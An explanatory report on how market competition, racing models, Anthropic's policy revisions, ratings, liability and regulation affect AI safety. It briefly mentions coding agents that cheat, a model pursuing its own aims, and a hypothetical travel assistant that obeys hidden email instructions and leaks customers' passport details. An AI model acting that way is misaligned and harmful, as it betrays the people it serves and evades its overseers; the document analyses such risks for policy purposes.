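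Ramp's October figures allow a rough estimate of what OpenAI lost by delaying its new model. OpenAI's share of businesses was flat that month, after rising by about 0.8 percentage points in September and 0.1 in August. If the new model would have brought another gain of 0.8 points, OpenAI lost about 8 in every 1,000 of Ramp's businesses to the delay. The true loss could easily be zero, since OpenAI's share had barely risen in August either.

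SpaceXAI's growth that month showed that businesses were still trying new suppliers, but they could do so without closing their OpenAI accounts. Kharazian reports that OpenAI's customers even spent slightly more on its models than in September.

OpenAI soon caught up. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and on November 17 Epoch AI reported that the model roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on a scale that combines many tests. A company with another strong model on sale and a replacement nearly ready could withstand a month's delay. The same delay could do much more harm to a company with neither, especially if a rival already had a better model.

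### Costs that engineering hasn't removed

Better classifiers can reduce false alarms about medicine because most medical questions differ clearly from a request for a biological weapon. They help less with security work, because a bank testing its own defences may send the same commands as a thief trying to break in. Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration tests and attack programs to weaker models.

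Anthropic checks the customer as well as the request. Security professionals and biologists can apply for access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for their work. This makes the model more useful to them, but they have to prove who they are and wait for approval. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so a hospital in Germany that wanted to test its own network had to wait or use another tool.

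Some safeguards also create work for software developers. Rivals sometimes copy a model by training their own on its answers and reasoning. To make this harder, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. It expects that a few customers will need to change their programs when it applies the rule to existing accounts. Anthropic considers copying dangerous because the copy may lack safeguards, but it also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from selling cheaper imitations.

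Anthropic doesn't charge for its new system, but a customer that keeps the logs in its own cloud account still pays the cloud supplier to store, read and move them. A large bank will hardly notice the bill, and its security staff can review the warnings.

The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A lawyer who works alone may owe clients the same confidentiality as a large firm, but has much less power to make Anthropic redesign a safeguard.

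## Does competition make AI companies safer or more careless?

OpenAI offered cautious businesses, such as banks, a safeguard that let them keep control of their data, and Anthropic soon offered one too. Competition for these customers gave them what they wanted. But it could make AI less safe for everyone else if a company that stops to test a new system falls behind one that doesn't. Several economists and computer scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models of competing companies. Their results differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about who is harmed by an unsafe system and how soon anyone discovers the danger.

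### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Choi and colleagues ask when a company should release an AI system that may turn out to be dangerous. They start with a company that has no rivals. With harm D, liability L, consumer benefit C and a profit of 1, as before, its interests match society's when

(D − L) / L = C / 1.

The left side divides the harm the company doesn't pay for by the harm it does pay for. The right side divides what consumers gain by what the company earns. With harm of 100 and liability of 20, the left side is 80/20 = 4, so consumers must gain 4 for every 1 the company earns. In a single period, the company and society would then both want a release whenever the chance of disaster is below 4.8% (1/21 for the company, 5/105 for society).

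The company is too eager if consumers gain only 1, as in the earlier example, but too cautious if they gain 9, which raises society's limit to 9.1%. The company ignores part of the harm and part of the benefit, and these errors cancel out only when they are in proportion.

Suppose two identical companies can each release their system immediately or spend a period testing it first. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the company withdraws it if it isn't. As before, a company that is the only one to release a safe system early secures more than half the market.

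Here is an example with invented numbers. Each system has a 6% chance of being unsafe, liability is 20, and testing would catch every fault. A company that releases immediately and alone expects to lose 0.26 in the first period (0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.26). If both companies release immediately, they split the market and the loss, so each expects to lose 0.13. Each company weighs these losses against the value of a head start, which is the extra market share multiplied by the chance that both systems are safe. That chance is about 91% if the systems' risks are moderately similar.

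| Share the early company keeps | Value of the head start | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | Both test first |
| 70% | 0.18 | Both test first, or both release at once |
| 80% | 0.27 | Both release at once |

In all three rows, the companies would earn the most in total if both tested. When the early company keeps 80%, each releases immediately, whatever the other does. When it keeps 70%, each would test if it trusted the other to test, but a company that expects its rival to rush will rush too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Such a race is more likely when companies build their systems in similar ways, because both systems are then more likely to be safe, and a company that waits is more likely to find a rival already established.

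Similar systems can also make companies delay release. Suppose two companies' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. There is a 7% chance that they are unsafe, testing catches a fault three times out of four, and a company that releases early keeps 60% of the market. If one company releases at once, it expects to earn 0.09 over the two periods, while its rival waits to see what happens and expects to earn 0.37. If both wait, each expects to earn 0.16. Neither will go first because the first to release earns less than if both wait, even though their combined earnings would be higher (0.46 rather than 0.32).

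Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is too low only in terms of the companies' profits. If an unsafe system would do society 100 units of harm and a safe one would give consumers only 1 unit of benefit, society is better off in this example when both companies wait. The researchers find that as the chance of disaster rises, companies tend to go from racing, to waiting for each other, to not releasing early at all.

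Whether AI companies race depends largely on how much they gain from being first. For AI sold to businesses, a head start of a few months seems to bring little advantage. Anthropic held back its strongest model for two months in 2026 without visibly losing customers, and many businesses pay several suppliers. A head start would matter much more if a company could use its best system to build the next one faster than its rivals.

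Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and so prevent further harm. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice better than one that has already helped someone make a weapon. In their model, companies also can't make their systems safer and can only choose when to release them.

### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every company, including those that lost the race.

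More companies make this race more dangerous. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more companies leads each to put a larger share of its own resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

When enough companies are racing to reach AGI, they keep going even though they expect that reaching it would do the winner more harm than good. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if it goes well, but there is an even chance that it instead causes a catastrophe worth −20 to every company. The winner's expected value is then 5 − 10 = −5. If five equal companies are racing, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected value is 1 − 10 = −9 if it stays in. If it drops out and the others carry on with the same risk, its expected value is −10. Each company therefore does better by staying in, so all five keep racing.

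UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, describes a more hopeful result. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The competitors probably slow down because they need less speed to keep up with a slow rival. But they would have little reason to do so if the cautious company could drop its commitment as soon as the race became close.

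Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. When there are only a few, AGI also becomes safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. When there are many, the danger rises. Nobody knows which case describes today's handful of leading developers.

These results come from the trade-off between speed and safety. That trade-off is weaker for alignment work that also improves the product, such as training a coding agent not to cheat, than for safeguards that customers never notice, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government, or for long tests before a release.

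*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government or a binding promise forcing them to. At every moment, each chooses a speed between a complete pause and an all-out race. Once the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the companies are level with each other, they can both pause while safety research catches up when they are only slightly past the safe point, but they race when they are far past it. This suggests that companies should agree on a pause early, since a pause is harder to sustain once the technology is far ahead. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies, they may still race if each expects the other to.

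### Competing to have fewer accidents

Competition looks much better for safety when a company's own customers punish it for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that sells its system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The AI company first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency decides how much training to add and how much to sell.

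The agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take bookings from the others, but the industry gains little when a booking moves from one agency to another.

Suppose that doubling safety training halves the cost of avoidable accidents, and that the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, two agencies trying to outdo each other would each aim for about 15% more safety training than would maximize their joint profit, and five would each aim for about 53% more. Yet each of the five would do about 17% less training than each of the two, because it sells less and so has less to lose from accidents.

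The AI company may do too little general training. This training makes every agency safer, but the company gets only part of that benefit back in fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, has the same bargaining power as each agency, and must do four times as much general training to help an agency twice as much. If training costs the same for everyone and the agencies also do some, the AI company does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by paying it to do more, but they don't reach such a deal because they negotiate separately.

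Tsoy's encouraging result depends on the agencies paying for accidents. It covers toxic answers and bad advice but deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The main comparisons also leave out direct harm to the agencies' customers, so safety spending that is too high for the industry could still be too low for the public.

### Newcomers that face less scrutiny

Companies don't always compete under the same safety demands. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a hypothetical established company and a newcomer, each training an AI system. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Each company decides how many of its training examples teach the system to perform well and how many teach it to be safe. The newcomer succeeds if its system performs at least as well as the established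 company's.

The newcomer can catch up with a limited amount of data even if the established company has an unlimited amount, because the established company's safety training limits how well its system can perform. The researchers also calculate how much data the newcomer needs, using values suited to language models. At first, the newcomer's data has to grow as fast as the established company's. Later it can grow more slowly, so that if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. Eventually the newcomer needs no more data, however much the established company adds.

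Much of this advantage disappears if the newcomer faces a similar standard. Halving the gap between the two standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the gap is already smaller.

This makes a concentrated market easier to enter, but the newcomer gets in by being less safe. The result depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that safety reduces performance. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking do reduce it, but better alignment often doesn't. The second is that newcomers escape scrutiny. Grok was far less popular than ChatGPT, but it still attracted lawsuits and bad publicity over its sexualised images.

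### Why the researchers reach different answers

In the market Tsoy describes, the businesses that use an AI system bear the losses from its mistakes, so competition rewards companies whose systems make fewer of them. In the race described by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a company that spends an extra year preventing a catastrophe loses time to its rivals, even though they also benefit from the prevention.

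The system that Choi and colleagues describe falls between these two. It harms the public, but its maker bears part of the harm and can withdraw the system. In the market that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe, the same failure would hurt one company more than the other.

These researchers also mean different things by competition. For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it increases when more companies join the race. For Choi and colleagues, it means two companies decide separately instead of together. Tsoy varies both the number of businesses and how similar their services are, so two travel agencies compete more when their services are nearly identical.

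Real AI companies compete in several of these contests at once. Anthropic has to make Claude Code reliable to keep its customers, while also racing OpenAI and Google to build much stronger systems. Competition can therefore make a company's current products better behaved but leave it less time to make the next ones safe.

### Did Anthropic pull its rivals up?

None of these researchers allows for a company that changes its rivals' behaviour by setting a good example. Anthropic has hoped to do this since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about what it would do if its models became dangerous. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar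 policies, which might then become industry standards or laws.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies broadly similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) within a few months of its release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026. Anthropic says some companies have also begun using classifiers like its own to block help with biological weapons. Using these classifiers is better evidence of adoption than publishing a policy, because it changes what people can do with the model.

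Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for these policies. METR, an evaluation group, introduced the idea in 2023, before any company had tried it, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Governments also pressed companies to adopt it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many AI developers promised to write such policies, and some might have done so even if Anthropic had never published one.

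The timing also counts against the claim that a company's commercial success leads rivals to improve their safety practices. In 2023 Anthropic was still far smaller than OpenAI, which had no reason to fear losing customers over a safety document. It seems that a small company with a good reputation among researchers could set an example, but this is little evidence on whether commercial success makes rivals follow.

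Copying a policy is also easier than carrying it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures but finds little evidence of how well these work over the long term.

The rivalry over data retention mainly gave customers the privacy they wanted. Stronger evidence for the race to the top would be a rival adding an expensive protection for the public after losing customers to Anthropic over safety, but there is no clear example of that.

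Anthropic has since promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better than its own and the cost is similar. This could help good safeguards spread, and Williams and Freund would like other companies to promise the same. But the cost condition excludes expensive safeguards, which are the ones competition is most likely to discourage.

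### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic has revised its policy several times. These are some of the most important changes listed in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) and by Williams and Freund.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised safeguards before dangerous models, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover rivals that reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
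| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its next level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause and began publishing risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | Let its independent trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers |

The 2025 change narrowed a standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. The company called the revision minor, and its models did get much stronger protection that month, but removing one of the hardest requirements made the standard easier to meet.

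Something similar happened in early 2026. Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own aims. On February 10, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence. It published a report on the model's risks anyway. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

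The same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards couldn't keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) called the change "one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the AI industry yet". Many of the strictest measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic will adopt them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

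Anthropic gave a competitive reason, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that no company could meet some of the old requirements by itself. The research organisation RAND has judged that security against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

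Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep, and they value the new risk reports. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

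They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have clauses like this, one careless developer could give all of them grounds to lower their standards.

The old promise was also a poor test of the theory that a credible commitment slows rivals. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the promise had an exception for careless competitors, and rivals had good reason to doubt it too. Anthropic's explanation for dropping the promise suggests that rivals had not slowed down enough for Anthropic to pause safely.

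Not all the changes weakened the policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its new reports cover some models it uses internally but hasn't released. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this was right, but this isn't a commitment to pause that competitors can rely on.

### What success has done to Anthropic

On the day Anthropic went public in November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September and accused it of recklessness, spoke at the protest.

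Some of Anthropic's former allies have become even harsher critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to preserve its cautious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

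An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had tried to show "that it’s possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". The company says it still aims for AI that puts safety and people at the centre. Its critics mostly share these aims but doubt that its decisions still serve them.

Insiders have voiced doubts too. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work on Anthropic's first classifiers against misuse, resigned in February 2026, before the policy changed. Choi and colleagues quote a letter in which Sharma wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma worked on the safeguards, so this account deserves some weight, but it leaves out which decisions the pressure changed.

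The stock listing can't explain everything the critics object to. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before its shares began trading, and Nolan's article appeared only nine days after trading began. Preparing for a listing may have influenced earlier decisions, but it is too soon to tell how public shareholders will affect the company.

Commercial success had probably made the promise harder to keep well before then. In 2023 Anthropic had little revenue to lose from a pause. By February 2026 it was earning hundreds of times as much, and it has since committed to buying so much cloud computing that a long pause could leave it unable to pay for it.

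Even so, Anthropic might have dropped the promise if it had stayed small. In 2023 its models were far below the highest danger thresholds, so promising to stop there required no sacrifice. By 2026 they were getting close, and for the first time the promise could have forced the company into an expensive pause. A struggling company might have abandoned the promise sooner because it could not have afforded to pause.

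Commercial success also funds some kinds of safety. Anthropic can afford to train better classifiers, employ more researchers and work with large customers on new safeguards. By April 2026 it had started the ambitious security projects it had promised in February. A rich company can pay for protections like these without slowing down. But it would need extra months to test a dangerous model properly, and its rivals would carry on during that time however much money it had. Its large bills also make such delays harder to sustain.

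## What would make safety count for more in the market?

An AI company that delays a dangerous model mostly protects people who will never pay it. Governments, insurers and large customers can make this caution less costly by helping buyers see which models are safe, making someone pay for more of the harm models cause, making it easier for buyers to switch, or setting a minimum safety standard for every seller.

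The earlier example, in which everyone uses the safer model's rival, shows roughly how much the first two changes could do. The safer model prevents 0.3 of harm to its user and 0.7 to strangers, and its refusals make it worth 0.1 less to the user. Nobody switches to it until its lead is above 0.5.

| What buyers know and pay for | Safer model's lead |
|---|---|
| They give its safety claims an even chance of being true | 0.05 |
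| They trust a rating that confirms the claims | 0.2 |
| They must pay for half the harm to strangers but still doubt the claims | 0.225 |
| They trust the rating and must pay for half the harm | 0.55 |

Only the change in the last row of the table is enough to make buyers start switching. Buyers who will have to pay for harm to strangers still need to know which model prevents it.

### How crash tests made car safety visible

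Someone comparing two cars in a showroom can't tell which would protect them better in a crash. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, started its own tests to push carmakers beyond what the law required. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, so buyers don't need to understand the engineering.

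Good ratings seem to help sales, at least briefly. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), dealers said sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41% in the week after it did well in a new front-crash test. Sales of the Subaru Forester rose 14% after a good rating, while those of the Jeep Patriot, which got a poor one, fell 2%. These figures come from dealers and cover only a week or so. Korenok, Hoffer and Millner (2009) found that restyling had the largest effect on the market shares of cars and light trucks, while adding safety equipment had very little effect on demand. Perhaps public ratings sway buyers more than added equipment does, or perhaps the ratings' effect soon fades.

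There is better evidence that ratings changed the cars themselves. IIHS introduced a side-crash test in 2003, and by 2012 about 90% of the cars it rated earned a good rating in it. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that better performance in the institute's tests saved about 48,000 lives in the United States between 1999 and 2024.

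The researchers compared actual deaths with the number they would expect if the share of good cars had never risen. Suppose a good rating halves the risk of death, and good cars go from 20% to 90% of those on the road. If 5,500 people then die in a year, 9,000 would have died with the old mix, so the improvement saved 3,500 lives. The researchers work for IIHS and didn't adjust for drivers' age or cars' weight. But most of their estimates of how much a good rating reduces the risk are close to those of earlier studies that did adjust for such factors.

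Car safety ratings also have weaknesses that AI ratings would share. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* points out that carmakers have a reason to design for the particular tests whose scores appear on window stickers. IIHS introduced a crash test in 2012 that hit the driver's side of the front, and in 2017 it added one for the passenger's side to make sure carmakers improved both. A test also becomes less useful once nearly everyone passes. *Vehicle Safety*, a 2005 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the government's ratings had become so similar that they gave carmakers little reason to improve further. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 for much the same reason.

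### What an AI rating would need

An AI rating would have to cover the product a business installs, because the risk depends on what that product lets the model do. The tester would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, which can happen several times a year, and keep the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

A tester can detect rare failures more easily than a single customer can, because the tester can run far more tasks. In the earlier example, a badly aligned model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks and a well-aligned one once in a million. If the tester gave each model 300,000 tasks and passed models with at most one serious failure, about 96% of well-aligned models would pass, but only about 20% of badly aligned ones. A test this accurate would also keep careful makers in the market in the earlier example where they left because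 buyers couldn't identify them. The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as at work, so the test tasks would have to look like ordinary jobs.

Someone would have to pay for all this. Insurers have given IIHS and its sister organisation about $600 million over the years, which makes sense because they pay for injuries. Insurers would have a similar reason to fund AI tests only if they covered the damage AI does, and some have started to exclude it.

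Crash ratings mostly describe how well a car protects the people inside it, often the buyer's own family. A score for how well an AI model prevents misuse would be more like a pedestrian safety rating. Many customers would ignore it, though a regulator or an insurer might not.

### Making someone pay for the harm

The payment-card industry found a way to make businesses buy safety equipment that had mostly protected banks. American cards once stored their details only on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could easily copy. Cards with chips were much harder to counterfeit, but shops needed new readers. If a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank usually bore the loss (Hackett, 2015), so the shop had little reason to buy a reader.

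In October 2015 the big card networks began assigning the loss from a counterfeit card to whichever party had done least to adopt chips, according to the law firm Orrick (2015). If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read it, the shop paid. Suppose a shop attracts $2,000 of counterfeit purchases a year, and a chip reader that would prevent them costs it $500 a year. Before the change, the reader would have cost the shop $500 and saved the bank $2,000. Afterwards, it would have saved the shop a net $1,500.

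EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* stresses that shops were not required to buy chip readers, but those that didn't risked having to pay for fraud. Within a few years, the number of American merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million, or about 75% of storefronts, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS. Counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by 80%, according to Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019). However, chips don't protect online purchases, so thieves could still use stolen card numbers there.

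Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change. This was unfair to those who had already bought readers but couldn't switch them on until the industry had certified them. Five months after the change, four in five merchants hadn't turned theirs on, mainly because of a certification backlog, according to *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year*. Merchants sued, and Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging them for counterfeit purchases under $25.

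A similar rule could work for some AI failures. Suppose a travel agency's assistant obeys hidden instructions in an email and sends customers' passport details to a thief. The agency would pay if it had turned off a filter the model's maker offered for such instructions, and the maker would pay if it had never offered one. Makers would then have a reason to offer the filter, and agencies would have a reason to leave it on.

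This would be harder to arrange than the card rule. A bank knows which shop accepted a counterfeit card and how much the fraud cost. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent letter may never find out that a model wrote it, let alone which one. AI also has no single safeguard as well tested as the chip, so courts would have to decide what a careful company should have installed.

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a twentieth of that. Making the company liable for the whole trillion wouldn't make it more careful unless it also had to hold enough insurance to pay, and no insurer could easily cover a loss that large.

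### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI's chatbots were popular with teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had exchanged sexualised messages with one of its chatbots. Other families sued too. According to SoftwareSeni's *Character AI Lawsuits 2026*, a federal court in Florida let Garcia's negligence and product-liability claims go ahead in 2025, so a chatbot's maker could have to defend its design in court.

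Fortune reported that Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the court filings. Kentucky sued Character.AI the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first such case by a state.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its accounts suggest that legal action over the safety of its product was not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects figures from the chief executive's statement to the court, as first reported by 404 Media.

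| | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue in its best month ever | $5.3 million |

Character.AI's revenue would not have covered its computing bill even in its best month. In 2026, computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, at least $4.2 million more than the company earned. That gap, which excludes legal bills, was about half of the $8 million to $9 million a month it was losing by August. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed legal costs for part of its trouble but said its business would have been unsustainable even without those costs.

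The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI in ways these figures don't isolate. After the first suits, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which must have driven away some users. Investors may also have been less willing to rescue a company that families and states were suing. Most likely, Character.AI was already failing and the lawsuits made it harder to save.

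The lawsuits improved safety more through the changes the company made before its bankruptcy than through the bankruptcy itself. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company responded to the lawsuits with the limits on teenagers and messages directing users to mental-health services. The victims in these cases were easy to identify, and most were users of the product. Courts will find it harder to help when a model slightly harms each of a million people who never used it.

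Bankruptcy also limits what liability can achieve, since a bankrupt company may have too little money to pay everyone with a claim against it. Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In December a buyer won the chatbot platform with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The platform is due to keep running under its new owner.

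### What large buyers can demand

A large customer can write safety requirements into its contract. A hospital group could insist that its supplier report serious failures within a day, let an outside expert attack the model before each update, and pay a penalty if the model leaks a patient's record. A small clinic has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

Buyers can put more pressure on a supplier to add safeguards when they act together. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million to develop and each of five hospital groups brings the supplier $6 million in profit. Keeping one group wouldn't justify the expense, but if all five ask for the same safeguard and would otherwise leave, the supplier could lose $30 million. Once it has developed the safeguard, the supplier can offer it to other customers at little extra cost. It may still choose not to, as Anthropic did when it reserved its new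 privacy safeguards for eligible businesses.

Most private buyers will use this power to protect themselves, but governments could also use it to protect the public. They could refuse to buy from any company that doesn't test its models for dangerous abilities, or give extra points to bidders with good independent ratings. Suppliers that wanted government work would then have to run these tests, and would have a reason to seek good ratings, even if no private customer cared.

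Governments' buying power can also work against safety, as it did when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. A supplier with less money might have given in before a court could help it. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing their safety requirements before they invite bids and applying them to every bidder. Courts could then more easily recognise when a government was punishing a supplier.

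### Easier switching helps careless suppliers too

A portability rule could require AI companies to let customers export their conversation histories, saved instructions, and records of what each agent may access, in a format that other companies' products can read. It would help most with coding agents and control planes, which are the hardest to leave.

A company might gain $40,000 a year by switching to a safer coding agent because it would lose less work to mistakes. If switching costs $100,000 and the company plans only two years ahead, it keeps its current agent. If portability cuts the cost to $30,000, the company switches and comes out $50,000 ahead over those two years.

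If the company's supplier then introduces a safeguard against hacking that protects the public but costs the company $20,000 a year in delays, the company could save $40,000 over two years by switching to a less careful supplier. It wouldn't switch if moving cost $100,000, but it would if moving cost $30,000. The rule that helped a more reliable agent win this customer has also made it more expensive for a supplier to protect other people.

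Portability therefore helps buyers get more of what they already want. It encourages reliability and the kinds of security they can judge, but protecting strangers requires another measure, because customers could otherwise switch to a supplier that doesn't do it. The transfer also creates a security risk, since a file containing everything an assistant has stored about someone would be valuable to a thief. Suppliers would need to check carefully who was requesting it.

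### Laws that apply to every seller

A legal minimum removes the reward for dropping a safeguard, because customers who leave one supplier will find the same safeguard at the next. Current laws differ in how close they come to this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the rules in New York and California, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law, and The Next Web describes the European Union's new powers.

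| Law | When it applies | What it adds | Does it inform or bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Mostly informs |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Mostly informs |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large developers | Makes the information more reliable |
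| EU AI Act | European Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Official evaluation of models, limits on their sale, large fines | Can bind every seller in the EU |

The three state laws require large developers to make disclosures, but they don't set a minimum standard for how safe a model must be. In California a company must also follow the framework it publishes, but it can rewrite that framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Whistleblowers and journalists can still compare a company's behaviour with its written framework, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois should make false claims riskier.

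Ordinary buyers will learn less from these laws than their names suggest. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and incident reports go to officials, so an accounting firm still won't learn which assistant is most likely to invent an invoice number.

The European law comes closest to a minimum standard. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and the Commission can now test a model itself and restrict its sale. But the law leaves much of the detail to the companies' judgement, so the strictness of the standard will depend on what the Commission accepts.

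The penalties also differ. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

### Could the rules protect the largest companies?

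Critics of regulation often argue that it protects the companies it is meant to restrain, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that their challengers can't. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 0.004% if it is $50 billion. The EU's fines can also weigh more heavily on small companies, since the maximum of €15 million is 15% of a turnover of €100 million.

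This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a new, safer company will displace the leaders. New York deals with it by applying its requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares most newcomers, but it also helps careless ones, because looser standards make it easier to catch up, as Jagadeesan and colleagues found in their model. A small company can also build a dangerous AI model, especially if it starts from an open-weight one.

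It would be better to base the rules on what a model can do and have someone else pay for the tests. A small company with a harmless model would have to do almost nothing to comply, while one whose model could help make a biological weapon would face the same limits as Google. Car insurers already pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's ratings, so a new carmaker doesn't have to fund a crash laboratory to show that its car is safe. A fee that rises with each developer's revenue could pay for similar tests of AI models.

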